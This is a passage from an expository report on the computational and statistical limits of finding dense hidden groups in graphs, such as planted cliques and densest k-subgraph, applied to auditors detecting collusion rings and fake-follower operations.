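Their solution gives every account the same probability of membership. A set of accounts is more likely to all be members if a small tree of edges connects them, so linked pairs are more likely to belong together than unlinked ones. These probabilities pass every test that involves only a few accounts, even though no dense group exists. The solution also satisfies a further semidefinite constraint on pairs of accounts.

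For the stronger Lasserre hierarchy, also known as sum-of-squares, Bhaskara and colleagues could only prove a gap of about n^(2/53), which is 1.4 when n = 10,000. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (Jones, Potechin and colleagues, 2023) raised this to n^(1/4−ε) for every ε > 0, which essentially matches the ratio of the best known algorithm.

A sum-of-squares relaxation of degree D assigns a value to every product of up to D memberships, as if it were an average over possible dense groups. It requires the average of any squared expression to be at least zero, as a real average would be. Jones and colleagues constructed values that meet this requirement on random graphs with no unusually dense group, so the relaxation can't rule out such a group in those graphs.

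Their result covers k up to √n and every case in which the hidden group would have a lower log-density than the graph around it. It holds up to degree n^δ for some constant δ > 0, and solving a relaxation of that degree takes far longer than polynomial time. Unlike the hardness results based on Almost-ETH, it doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis. But it applies only to one family of algorithms, so a method outside that family could still do better.

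The 20-member ring in the example has a higher log-density than the platform, so it isn't one of these hard cases. The Lovász relaxation misses it because the relaxation's constraints are too weak. The 100-member ring with a link probability of 0.08 is in the hard range because its log-density is below the platform's. In large enough graphs of this kind, no polynomial-time sum-of-squares relaxation can reliably detect whether such a ring is present.

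## When can a small group hidden in a noisy graph be found?

The worst-case results give little information about typical graphs, and the failure of one relaxation doesn't rule out other fast methods. To study typical graphs, researchers hide a group in a random graph and work out how dense the group must be for an algorithm to find it. Below a certain density, no method can find the group because the graph doesn't contain enough information to single it out. Between this limit and a higher one, the group can be found in principle, but no known fast method finds it.

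### Detecting a ring and identifying its members

The planted dense subgraph model starts with n nodes and a randomly chosen group of k of them. Each pair of nodes is connected independently, with probability p if both are in the group and a lower probability q otherwise. The running example uses n = 10,000, k = 20, p = 0.5 and q = 0.01.

Detection means deciding whether a graph contains such a group or is random, with each edge present with probability q. Recovery means identifying the members. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) distinguishes weak recovery, in which the estimate has at least some fixed correlation with the true group, from strong recovery, in which the correlation approaches 1 as the graph grows. Exact recovery means identifying every member and nobody else.

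Detection can be much easier than recovery when the group is large. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts interact with one another at a rate of 0.015 instead of 0.01. This adds about 2,500 edges to the platform's usual total of 500,000, which has a standard deviation of about 700, so the total alone suggests unusual activity. But each member has only 5 extra links, half a standard deviation of an account's usual link count, and no method could list the members accurately. Detection also requires knowing the usual total to within half a percent, which is unlikely on a real platform.

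*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) considers hidden groups of any structure and finds that detecting a group and recovering its members depend on different properties of the group. If a group has a dense core and a few loosely attached members, the core can make the group detectable while the loose members make exact recovery impossible. For cliques, the thresholds for detection and recovery may coincide.

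### How much information the graph contains

The most powerful test for a small group is the scan test, which checks every set of k accounts and reports the one with the most links. It would take far too long to run, but it shows what could be detected with unlimited computing time.

The scan succeeds if chance is unlikely to produce a group as dense as the ring. For a given set of 20 ordinary accounts, which has 190 pairs, the probability that at least a fraction p of the pairs are linked is at most e^(−190·D), where

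D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D measures how strongly, on average, one pair's data distinguishes the ring from the background, in units called nats. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is 1.61, so the ring's 190 pairs provide 307 nats in total.

The scan compares about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets, or about e^142. The expected number of chance groups as dense as the ring is therefore at most e^(142−307), or about 10⁻⁷². By the same calculation, the densest group of 20 likely to arise by chance has at most about 55 links. The ring has 95 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so the scan would almost certainly detect it.

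Now suppose the ring's members interact less, with p = 0.2. The ring then has only about 38 links, and its 190 pairs provide 81 nats, well below the 142 needed. The expected number of groups of the same size that have at least 38 links by chance is around 10²⁵.

Such a group is easy to build from strangers. Any two accounts on the platform have about one contact in common, so we can start with a linked pair and keep adding accounts linked to two existing members. Once the group has about ten members, some outsider is usually linked to three of them. A group of 20 built this way has around 45 links, more than the ring. Even a perfect algorithm for DkS would therefore return a group of strangers. An investigator would need other data, such as more precise timing or the content of messages, rather than more computing power.

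The two quantities are equal when p is about 0.29, so the ring could hide from any search of this graph by dropping a little under half of its internal links.

### What fast tests can detect

The table compares the main tests. The conditions leave out constant factors, except for the eigenvector and scan tests.

| Test | When it works | Result on the example platform |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of edges | k²(p − q) is well above n√q | 93 extra edges, standard deviation 704 |
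| Number of links per account | k(p − q) is above √(nq log n) | 9 extra links, standard deviation 10 |
| Leading eigenvector | k(p − q) is above √(nq(1 − q)) | 9.8, threshold 9.95 |
| Counts of small patterns | the ring's log-density is above the platform's | 0.75, compared with 0.5 |
| Scan of all k-sets | information exceeds ln(number of sets) | 307 nats, 142 needed |

The total edge count is useless here because the ring raises it by only 0.13 standard deviations. Links per account are more informative, but about 1,700 ordinary accounts have more links than the average ring member. The best-connected ordinary account probably has about 140 links. A ring member would need around 40 extra links to stand out reliably, but it has only 19 fellow members to link to.

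The eigenvector test combines evidence from the whole graph. It subtracts q from every entry in the table of edges, so that the background averages zero, and computes the leading eigenvector of the result. The random background alone produces eigenvalues up to about 2√(nq(1 − q)), or 19.9. The ring adds a pattern of strength θ = k(p − q) = 9.8. If θ is above 9.95, the pattern produces an eigenvalue of about θ + 99/θ, just outside the background's range, and the leading eigenvector partly lines up with the ring. This ring is slightly below that threshold, so neither happens. Li describes the same sharp transition for noisy matrices in general.

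The ring falls just short of the threshold. A 21st member would raise the signal to 10.3, but the squared correlation between the eigenvector and the ring would still be only about 0.07. If the ring were a clique, the signal would be 19.8 and the squared correlation about 0.75, which is enough to identify most of the members.

Tests based on triangles do better than tests based on link counts. An ordinary account belongs to about 50 triangles, with a standard deviation of 12, while a ring member belongs to about 81. The ring member is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with less than 1 for its number of links.

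Counting the triangles on each edge works better still. The number of triangles that contain an edge is the number of contacts its two accounts share. Two linked ring members share about 4.5 contacts inside the ring and one outside it, while two ordinary accounts share about one. If we keep only the linked pairs with at least eight shared contacts, about 16 of the ring's 95 linked pairs remain, along with about five of the other 500,000. The 16 pairs overlap because they all come from the ring's 20 accounts, while the five chance pairs are scattered across the platform. The computation takes roughly 50 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

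van der Poel, Mao and McKenna (2026), in *Spectral Recovery of a Planted Triangle-Dense Subgraph*, study a related signal in a harder setting. Their hidden group has no extra edges at all, only extra triangles. Their algorithm gives each pair of nodes a signed triangle count, which subtracts the expected value from every edge before multiplying the three sides, and then takes the leading eigenvector of the table of counts. It recovers almost the whole group if kp^(3/4) is at least a constant times d√n, where p is the edge probability everywhere and d, which is at least 3, controls how many extra triangles the group has. With p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this requires k to be at least about 9,500 times the constant. The method is therefore no help on a sparse platform if the ring has triangles but no excess links.

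Small cliques provide the clearest signal in the example. The table shows the expected number inside the ring and elsewhere on the platform.

| Pattern | Inside the ring | By chance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 143 | 167,000 |
| Cliques of four | 76 | 416 |
| Cliques of five | 15 | 0.008 |

The 76 cliques of four are about 3.6 standard deviations above the normal count. This is good evidence that a ring exists, but it doesn't identify the ring, because most of the cliques found are innocent. Cliques of five almost never arise by chance in this model, so a single one is strong evidence of a ring and identifies five likely members. Searching for cliques of five is fast because the search only has to extend the few hundred cliques of four.

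Once we know some of the members, we can find the rest. Suppose we know ten. Another member has about five links to them on average, while an outsider has 0.1. If we require at least four links, we find 83% of the remaining members, and the expected number of false matches across the whole platform is only 0.02. Repeating the step with the larger group finds nearly everyone. It can still miss a member with very few links to the rest of the ring, but if we require at least five links to the ring, the expected number of missed members is about 0.2.

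Cliques of five can therefore reveal a ring that the leading eigenvector and the Lovász relaxation both miss, but groups of friends on a real platform would also form many such cliques.

### The square-root barrier

The planted clique is the best-studied case of a group that seems findable only in principle. Every pair of nodes is linked with probability ½, except that the members of the hidden group are all linked to each other. With 10,000 nodes, about 26,000 cliques of 20 arise by chance, so a planted clique of that size would be impossible to single out. An exhaustive search can find the planted clique once k slightly exceeds 2 log₂ n, or about 27. But every known polynomial-time algorithm needs k to be at least a constant times √n, which is 100 here.

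van der Poel and colleagues give a simple explanation for the square root. A clique member has extra links in proportion to k, while the number of links an ordinary node has varies by an amount in proportion to √n. When k is much smaller than √n, the extra links disappear in this variation. The same comparison governs the leading eigenvector.

The constant in front of √n has fallen over the years. Picking the nodes with the most links works when k is of order √(n log n), and a spectral algorithm from 1998 works at 10√n, according to Kunisky and Mao's *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). In 2015, message passing lowered this to 0.61√n. This method repeatedly updates the estimate of whether each node is in the clique, using the estimates for its neighbours. It takes about n² log n steps, close to the time needed to read the graph.

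Kunisky and Mao find cliques as small as 0.332√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices. They give each pair of nodes a value of +1 if it has an edge and −1 if it doesn't. For a pattern such as a tree, they multiply the values along its edges, then add up the products over all the places where the pattern could sit in the graph. In a random graph the products tend to cancel, but inside a clique every product is +1. One pattern gives a weak signal, so they combine a large family of patterns. Using only trees, the method finds cliques as small as message passing can, and a slightly richer family lets it find smaller ones.

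Adding up all the placements directly would take too long, so Kunisky and Mao assign random colours to the nodes and count only placements whose nodes all have different colours. They can compute this sum step by step for patterns that are close to trees.

We can find smaller cliques by guessing two members and keeping only the nodes linked to both. If the guess is right, the rest of the clique remains but only about a quarter of the other nodes do, so the clique is now twice as large relative to the square root of the graph's size. When k is near √n, a random pair has about a 1/n chance of being right, so each halving of the clique size multiplies the running time by about n. The running time is still polynomial if k is 0.01√n, for example, but not if k is n^0.4, because the number of halvings then grows with log n.

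The planted clique hypothesis, which several of the hardness results for DkS assume, makes this barrier precise: no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the clique if k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. Researchers can't prove it with current methods, so the evidence consists mainly of proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail:

- **Sum-of-squares relaxations.** A relaxation of degree d, which takes n^(O(d)) time, can't find cliques of size n^(1/2−c√(d/log n)) or smaller, for some constant c. Kunisky and Mao point out that this doesn't quite cover every size below √n.
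- **Low-degree polynomials.** These tests compute a polynomial in the edge variables and compare it with a threshold. They include counts of edges, triangles and other small patterns, and they can approximate many spectral methods. Li reports that for cliques much larger than log n and much smaller than √n, polynomials fail exactly when their degree grows more slowly than (log n)². A degree of (log n)² corresponds to a running time of about n^(log n), which the best known algorithms achieve.
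- **Statistical queries.** These algorithms never examine individual data points and can only ask for averages, each of which comes with some error. Manurangsi and colleagues note that n^(Θ(log n)) is the best possible running time for this class too.

These classes cover most of the techniques that have worked on similar problems, but an algorithm of a new kind could still succeed. Under a well-known conjecture, when low-degree polynomials fail, so does every comparably fast algorithm that tolerates some noise. Li notes recent counterexamples to this conjecture but still considers the low-degree method a valuable guide.

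The planted clique hypothesis appears to have remained unrefuted through autumn 2026. Manurangsi still treats it as open in his revision of 28 October, written after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. The new 3SAT algorithm doesn't directly undermine it, because that algorithm is far slower than the n^(O(log n)) methods that already find planted cliques.

Still, confidence in such conjectures should probably be lower than it was a year ago. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a previously unpublished text, written about two years earlier, on why people believed two conjectures about running times, and describes that text as dated. One was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps. People believed it mainly because many had tried to do better and failed. According to the text, the case for P ≠ NP is stronger,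 because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. A fast planted clique algorithm isn't known to do this. Lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms support the planted clique hypothesis, but they don't rule out a fast algorithm outside those classes.

### The gap for groups that aren't cliques

The planted clique model has a dense background graph, but most interaction graphs are sparse. In *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials*, Dhawan, Mao and Wein (2023) find the corresponding limits when p, q and k/n are all fixed powers of n. Their results also cover hypergraphs, in which one interaction can involve more than two nodes.

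Dhawan and colleagues show that, for groups smaller than √n, a test based on pattern counts succeeds when the group's log-density is above the graph's, and low-degree polynomials fail when it is below. Their lower bound covers degrees up to n^(o(1)), well beyond what a polynomial-time algorithm would normally need. The usual calculation fails here because a planted group occasionally contains an exceptionally dense core, and these rare cases dominate the average, so their proof excludes such cases before calculating.

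For small groups, the detection threshold matches the threshold at which the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues can recover the group. So if a fast test can detect a small ring, a fast algorithm can generally identify its members. For groups larger than √n, the best known fast detection test is to count the total edges, and recovery requires a stronger signal than detection.

Dhawan and colleagues also distinguish detection from refutation, proving that a graph contains no group of a given density. Refutation is at least as hard as detection, so an algorithm that can't rule out a ring may still detect one. The sum-of-squares lower bounds for DkS concern refutation, and Dhawan and colleagues' result is separate evidence that detection is hard.

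For large groups, Li gives new evidence that recovery is hard even when detection is easy. Li turns a recovery algorithm into a test for whether a graph contains a planted group. The test hides part of the data, runs the algorithm on the rest, and checks whether the accounts it names are also unusually connected in the hidden part. A graph without a planted group would almost never pass this check, so a good recovery algorithm would yield a test with almost no false alarms. Li shows that low-degree polynomials can't separate the two kinds of graph that well. If other fast algorithms have the same limits, no fast test can be that accurate, so recovery must be hard too.

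Li also describes a sharper result from 2025 for groups much larger than √n, in sparse graphs where p is a fixed multiple of q. When k(p − q) is below √(nq/e), or about 0.61√(nq), low-degree polynomials recover essentially nothing. Above that threshold, researchers expect a form of message passing to recover the group. The theorem doesn't apply to the example platform, because the ring has only 20 members, far fewer than √n = 100. The formula would give a threshold of 6, well below the ring's signal of 9.8, but message passing might not work as well for such a small group.

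All these results describe very large graphs and can be misleading for a platform with 10,000 accounts. The calculations in powers of n ignore logarithms, which matter a lot at this size. The log-density rule predicts that a fast algorithm can find a ring of 20 when p is above about 0.22, but the scan calculation shows that no method can do so reliably until p reaches about 0.29.

On this platform, the scan would also fail to find the ring of 100 members with a link probability of 0.08, which is in the hard range for fast algorithms. The ring's 4,950 pairs provide only 490 nats of information, and singling out a group of 100 requires about 557.

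The gap is easier to see on a larger platform, such as one with a million accounts, 1,000 links per account and a ring of 1,000 members. There is enough information to find the ring when p is above about 0.011. The leading eigenvector needs p above 0.033, and message passing might work above 0.02. At p = 0.015, which is in the gap, each member would have about 15 links to other members, compared with 1 in a random group of that size, but none of these fast methods would be likely to find the ring.

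For a ring of 20 on the smaller platform, the gap may be narrow. At p = 0.35, the ring would rarely contain a clique of five. But it would contain about 190 groups of eight accounts with at least 18 of their 28 possible links, and the expected number of such groups elsewhere is 0.03. A search that grew groups one account at a time would probably find some of them.

### Missing and spurious links

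Real logs omit some interactions and record others that mean nothing. In the model, missing links lower p, and perhaps q as well, while spurious links raise q. The table shows how such errors affect the example. A search needs about 142 nats.

| Change | p | q | Information in nats | Cliques of five in the ring | Cliques of five by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.01 | 307 | 15 | 0.008 |
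| 40% of all links missing | 0.3 | 0.006 | 176 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| 40% of the ring's links missing | 0.3 | 0.01 | 148 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Twice as many background links | 0.5 | 0.02 | 242 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 60% of the ring's links missing | 0.2 | 0.01 | 81 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

Errors in the graph damage the clique search well before they remove the information needed to find the ring. A clique of five needs ten links, so losing 40% of the links leaves only 0.6% of the cliques. Doubling the rate of background links multiplies the number of chance cliques by about 1,000. In both cases a scan could still find the ring, but a fast search would need larger patterns that tolerate a few missing links.

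Losing links at random across the whole platform does less harm than losing them only inside the ring, because the background becomes sparser too. If 40% of the links were missing inside the ring and none outside it, finding the ring would depend on luck, because it would have about 57 links, give or take 6, and chance can produce groups with nearly 55.

The model also assumes that errors are random, but a ring can choose its links. If each member dropped nine outside contacts, members would have no more links than anyone else, but the ring would be just as dense. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* studies a "semi-random" version of the problem that allows changes of this general kind. Such changes can defeat a method that relies on the background being random, even though they seem only to make the group clearer.

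Added links can also shift suspicion to innocent accounts. Ames points out that k extra links are enough to change the answer. If an outsider has links to all 20 members of the example ring, replacing the least connected member with that outsider produces a denser group, so an exact search would report an innocent account in place of a real member. A ring could arrange this by having every member contact the same popular seller or helpful moderator.

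## Does worst-case hardness limit detection in real graphs?

The hardness results might suggest that a platform can't reliably detect collusion rings. The argument has two premises:

1. To detect a ring, an auditor has to solve DkS.
2. No fast algorithm solves DkS on every graph, even approximately.

In the argument that no auditor can detect rings reliably on a large platform, the first premise is mostly false. The second is probably true, but a method that fails on some graphs may still work on the graph an auditor has.

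### What an auditor needs to find

An auditor doesn't need the densest group. Suppose an algorithm returns ten members of the example ring and ten strangers. This group has about 24 edges, a quarter of the ring's 95, so it is a poor solution to DkS. But it contains half the ring, which is probably enough to start an investigation. Conversely, if the ring is sparse, the best solution to DkS can consist entirely of strangers.

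Auditors also often have information that isn't in the graph, such as a suspect named in a complaint, which lets them look for the ring without searching through groups of 20. In the example, a suspect who belongs to the ring has about 110 contacts, 9 or 10 of whom are also members. The suspect shares an average of five or six contacts with each of these members, but only about one with an ordinary contact. If the auditor lists the contacts who share at least five contacts with the suspect, the list will contain, on average, about six ring members and 0.5 innocent accounts. The auditor can then look for other accounts with several links to the list.

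Timestamps can turn DkS into an easier problem. Suppose the auditor learns that the whole ring registered in the same week, along with 480 other accounts. Among these 500 accounts, the ring has 4.75 edges per node and the others have about 2.4. The ring is now almost certainly the densest group of any size, or very close to it, so the maximum-flow algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

A suspect is less useful if the graph contains too little information. If ring members interact with probability 0.2, the ring provides 81 nats. Singling out the ring takes 142 nats, and knowing one member reduces that only to about 136. A second type of edge would help more. If messages and payments were independent records, each with p = 0.2 and q = 0.01, they would together provide 163 nats. They are rarely independent, because friends both message and pay each other.

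### What the hardness theorems cover

The theorems rest on unproved hypotheses and describe what happens as graphs grow arbitrarily large, so they don't imply a definite limit on detection among 10,000 accounts. The graphs in their proofs are also unlike a platform's interaction graph. In Manurangsi's proof, a logical formula determines every edge.

Colluders can't arrange a whole platform this way, because they control only the links that involve their own accounts. In the example, about 200,000 of the 50 million pairs of accounts, or 0.4%, include a ring member. *On Finding Randomly Planted Cliques in Arbitrary Graphs* (2025) studies a model, proposed by Uriel Feige, in which the graph can be anything but the clique's location is random. This model fits the colluders' situation better than the worst case does.

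However, hard cases can arise without anyone designing them. The planted clique problem seems hard on purely random graphs, and so does finding a ring of 1,000 among a million accounts when each member has only about 15 links inside the ring. The argument that rings are undetectable therefore has some force for medium-sized and large rings that are only slightly denser than the background. It is weaker for the example's ring of 20, which a search for cliques of five would find.

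### When an opponent changes the graph

Random graphs may also be too easy a test, because a method can exploit regularities that real platforms don't have. Researchers check for this with semi-random models, in which an opponent alters part of a random graph before the algorithm sees it.

In the mildest version, the opponent may delete any edges except those inside the hidden group. Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022) point out in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* that such deletions defeat methods based on link counts or eigenvalues, although semidefinite relaxations still find cliques of order √n.

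*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* shows that the deletions don't affect what an exhaustive search can recover. The search picks the candidate group with the most edges. Deleting edges outside the true group can lower other candidates' edge counts but not the true group's, so if the true group had the most edges before, it still does.

Detection is different, because an auditor must also recognise a platform without a ring, and the opponent may have deleted edges there too. Elimelech and Huleihel (2025), in *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models*, show that these deletions make sparse hidden groups, such as stars and chains, undetectable even with unlimited computing time. Dense groups such as cliques remain detectable. Tests based on the total number of edges or the largest number of edges at any node fail, so Elimelech and Huleihel propose a semidefinite test. It works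 if the number of edges in the hidden pattern, divided by the nuclear norm of the pattern's adjacency matrix, is at least of order √n. For a clique of k nodes this ratio is k/4, so this condition requires k to be at least of order √n, as in the random case.

The theorem assumes that p and q stay fixed as the graph grows, so it doesn't directly cover sparse platforms. On the example platform, deletions wouldn't protect the ring from a search for cliques of five, because they can only remove cliques that arise by chance, not the ring's own.

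But Elimelech and Huleihel also describe earlier evidence that deletions make recovery harder when the hidden group isn't a clique. Below a certain density, fast algorithms seem unable to recover even part of the group, although doing so is possible in principle.

Feige and Joe Kilian's semi-random model gives the opponent more power. The clique's links to outsiders start out random, but the opponent can delete any of them and rearrange all the links among outsiders. Colluders with many fake accounts could do some of this, but the model is also useful when nobody is interfering. In *Does robustness imply tractability?*, Steinhardt (2017) notes that real networks contain many dense communities, and that a guarantee may fail if it depends on a wrong model of them. Because the semi-random model allows arbitrary links among outsiders, the auditor doesn't have to model ordinary users.

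An algorithm can't always identify the true clique in this model, because the opponent can build other cliques that look just like it. Researchers therefore look for algorithms that either return a short list containing the true clique or identify it from one randomly chosen member.

Steinhardt proves that even with a known member, no method can recover a clique much smaller than √n, however long it runs. In the purely random model, a clique slightly larger than 2 log₂ n can be recovered if time is unlimited. The proof constructs graphs in which every account belongs to about √n/s equally plausible cliques of size s. The extra cliques give each account more links, but the increase is hard to notice if it is below about √n, the normal variation in link counts. With 10,000 accounts and s = 20, a suspect would belong to about five such cliques, and the auditor could only guess which one was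 real.

Fast algorithms have come close to this limit. Feige and Kilian's original algorithm needed the clique to be a fixed fraction of the graph. Guruswami and Wang (2025) describe later improvements by Charikar et al., McKenzie et al., Buhai et al., and Błasiok et al., and add their own, in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*. The table omits constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

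| Result | Smallest clique | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | n^(2/3) · (log n)^(1/3) | 970 | 24,000 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | n^(2/3) | 460 | 10,000 |
| Buhai and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 | n^(1/2+ε) | 250 | 4,000 |
| Błasiok and colleagues | √n · (log n)² | 8,500 | 190,000 |
| Guruswami and Wang | √(n log n) | 300 | 3,700 |
| Steinhardt's limit for any method | √n | 100 | 1,000 |

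The fourth row shows how misleading asymptotic results can be. The bound from Błasiok and colleagues eventually beats n^(2/3), but if the constants are equal, it does so only in graphs with more than about 10²⁰ nodes.

Guruswami and Wang prove a better bound for the algorithm that Błasiok and colleagues analyse. The algorithm represents each account's links as a list, with +1 for a link and −1 for no link. Two clique members' lists agree at all k positions that belong to the clique. Elsewhere, agreements and disagreements roughly cancel, leaving noise of order √n. A simple method is therefore to pick a random account and look for others whose lists match its list unusually well.

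An opponent might defeat this method by making outsiders' lists resemble those of particular members, so the algorithm picks three accounts and multiplies their lists entry by entry. If all three are in the clique, the product is still +1 at every clique position. There are far more triples than single accounts, so it is harder to make outsiders match enough of them. A final step keeps only the accounts linked to nearly everyone in the guessed group, since an outsider is linked to only about half the clique.

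The output is a list of about n/k groups. For a clique of 500 among 10,000 accounts, that is about 20 groups, few enough for a person to review. Knowing one randomly chosen member of the clique would be enough to identify the right group. But a real suspect may not be a random member, because a ring could leave its most expendable account exposed and give it few links to the others.

These results apply to cliques. For groups with missing links, Steinhardt conjectures a threshold of about √(n(p + q))/(p − q), ignoring logarithmic factors. With the example's p and q, the threshold is about 146 members, so the ring of 20 would be far too small to identify without assumptions about everyone else's behaviour.

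Overlapping groups also complicate detection. In Feige and Kilian's model, when the clique's links to outsiders are random, no other clique can share more than about log n members with it. This limit doesn't hold in graphs that link accounts sharing an attribute, such as a post or hashtag, because one shared item can create a clique that overlaps heavily with another. *Robust Algorithms for Finding Cliques in Random Intersection Graphs via Sum-of-Squares* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for a random model of such graphs. They work for cliques of about √(n log n) or more members, even after an opponent has deleted background edges and made some other changes.

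### Checking the answer on a single graph

Even though the problem is hard in the worst case, an auditor can sometimes prove how good an answer is on a particular graph. The proof uses a certificate, which is an upper limit on the density of every group of k members. If a heuristic finds a group whose density reaches that limit, no group of k members in the graph is denser.

The largest eigenvalue of the table of edges is one such limit, because no group's average degree can exceed it. On the example platform it is about 100, which is useless for a group of 20 because its average degree can't exceed 19 anyway. Subtracting q from every entry before computing the eigenvalue gives a tighter limit of about 20 + qk. For groups of 100, this limits the density to about 0.21, while the densest group of that size likely to arise by chance has a density of only about 0.09.

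*On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2011) finds a similar weakness on random graphs with edge probability ½. Eigenvalues can certify that no group of k exceeds the expected density by ε, but only when εk is large compared with √n. They are therefore little help in proving that a platform has no small ring.

Certificates have worked better on real networks. Konar and Sidiropoulos computed their upper limit by splitting the table of edges into two parts. The first is a much simpler table, for which an algorithm can find the best group exactly. The second is the remainder, which can add at most its largest singular value to any group's average degree. A more detailed first part gives a tighter limit but takes much longer, and they could use only the simplest version on most of their networks.

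Even so, the limit was tight enough to prove many of their groups of up to 100 nodes optimal. Larger groups usually fell short of the limit, but the true shortfall may be smaller, because the limit may be higher than any group of that size can reach. Several other methods also came close to the limit.

Greedy peeling gives a simpler certificate for cliques. Let d be the highest number of links any node has when peeling deletes it. A clique can have at most d + 1 members, because the first member deleted still has links to all the others.

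*Why Is Maximum Clique Often Easy in Practice?* (Walteros and Buchanan, 2020) compared this limit with the size of the largest clique. The table shows some of their results. The last graph is an artificial benchmark, and its time comes from older solvers that stopped after four hours without solving it.

| Graph | Nodes | Largest clique | Limit (d + 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP co-authors | 299,067 | 115 | 115 | 0.04 s |
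| Notre Dame web pages | 325,729 | 155 | 156 | 0.07 s |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 2,394,385 | 26 | 132 | 37 s |
| UK web pages | 18,520,486 | 944 | 944 | 16 s |
| brock800_1 | 800 | 23 | 488 | over 4 hours |

The limit of d + 1 on clique size is nearly exact on most of the large graphs, and their algorithm uses this. It lists the nodes in the order they were deleted. Each clique consists of its earliest member and some of that member's later neighbours, of which there are at most d. If the clique has almost d + 1 members, the algorithm has to discard only a few of these nodes. For every missing link, it must discard at least one of the two nodes involved, so it has few combinations to try. If g is the difference between d + 1 and the size of the largest clique, the running time is at most 1.28^g times a polynomial in n.

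The Wikipedia graph, which records communication between users, is the closest of these to an interaction graph. Its gap of 106 is by far the largest among the real networks in the table. For that gap, 1.28^g is about 2 × 10¹¹, yet the algorithm finished in 37 seconds, so even this more favourable theory overstates the difficulty. By contrast, some artificial graphs with only 1,000 or 2,000 nodes have taken hundreds of days of computing time.

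Other studies also find large cliques easy to locate in practice. *Parallel Maximum Clique Algorithms with Applications to Network Analysis and Storage* (2013) reports that a fast heuristic found the largest clique in all but one of the biological, collaboration and web networks tested. *Less is More* (2025), which presents a newer exact solver, observes that many datasets behave as if the problem were solvable in polynomial time.

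A ring with missing links needs a different search, such as one for plexes, groups in which each member may lack links to a few others. According to *Correlating Theory and Practice in Finding Clubs and Plexes* (2022), efficient methods for large graphs all start by shrinking the graph. An auditor could do this by repeatedly deleting accounts with fewer than five links, which can't remove a ring whose members each link to at least five other members. This may remove most accounts on a sparse network, but it would remove almost none on the example platform, where d is probably around 80.

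The clique solvers also solve DkS exactly whenever the graph contains a clique of at least k nodes, since any k of its members have density 1. In the DBLP graph, the largest clique probably comes from a single paper with 115 authors. That clique contains about 10²² groups of 20, all tied for the highest density. An auditor looking for a ring of 20 could therefore solve DkS in a fraction of a second without learning anything about collusion.

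### Which limits bind an auditor

The information in the graph, rather than computing power, often limits the detection of small rings. For the example's ring of 20, computing power probably matters only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.35.

The range is wider for larger rings, but better data can narrow it, so the choice of what counts as an edge can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In the ring of 1,000 among a million accounts, p is 0.015 and q is 0.001, and the leading eigenvector misses the ring. If a shorter time window removed 80% of the background links but kept the ring's, the ring's signal would be 14.8, just above the threshold of 14.1, and the leading eigenvector would begin to point towards the ring.

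On real networks, the main obstacle is often the assumption that the densest group is the suspicious one. Fast methods can find very dense groups in graphs with millions of nodes, but many of those groups are innocent. To rule them out, an auditor needs some model of how ordinary users interact. Steinhardt's theorem shows that without such a model, a clique much smaller than √n can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited computing power and a known member.

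## How well has dense-group search caught rings of human-run accounts?

Dense-group search has caught large operations that ran thousands of fake or hijacked accounts. It has done much worse on rings of about ten real people who already share interests, such as academics who arrange to review one another's papers.

Success is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the colluders on a real platform. Some researchers run an algorithm on real data and inspect a sample of the accounts it flags. This shows how many of those accounts collude, but not how many rings the algorithm missed. Others plant artificial rings in real data so that they know every member, but their results carry over only if real colluders behave like the planted ones.

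### Fake followers on Twitter

Businesses that sell followers or reviews use accounts they control to follow or review their customers. The sold links form a dense block in a graph with users on one side and "objects", such as products or followed accounts, on the other. The fake accounts can also follow celebrities or review popular products to look normal. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) calls these extra links camouflage and presents an algorithm designed to withstand it.

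FRAUDAR gives each link a weight of

1/log(d + 5),

where d is the number of links the object has. With natural logarithms, following an account with a million followers counts for 0.07, while following one with ten counts for 0.37. A group's score is the total weight of its internal links divided by its number of users and objects. Greedy peeling then finds a group with at least half the highest possible score.

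A link's weight depends only on the object, so adding camouflage links elsewhere doesn't lower the weight of a fake account's links to customers or change the block's score. If the weight depended on the user's number of links, camouflage would lower the score.

Hooi and colleagues also limit how much fraud the graph can contain. Suppose that a block has a fake accounts and b customers, and that at least a fraction λ of each customer's links are fake. Each customer has at most a fake links and therefore at most a/λ links in total, so every fake link weighs at least 1/log(a/λ + 5). If FRAUDAR returns a group with score g, no group scores above 2g. The block can therefore have at most

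2(a + b) · g · log(a/λ + 5)

fake links. On a TripAdvisor graph with about 82,000 users, the limit for 50 fake accounts and 100 products is a density below 2%. That is fewer than 100 fake reviews, or less than one per product.

The limit is much weaker for small rings because it grows roughly with a + b, while the number of possible links is a × b. If g = 1 and λ = ½, a ring of 20 accounts and 20 customers can have up to about 305 of its 400 possible links. For 10 accounts and 10 customers, the limit is 129, which is more than the 100 possible links. The limit also applies to every block in the graph, whether or not FRAUDAR returns it, so it doesn't ensure that the returned block is the fraudulent one.

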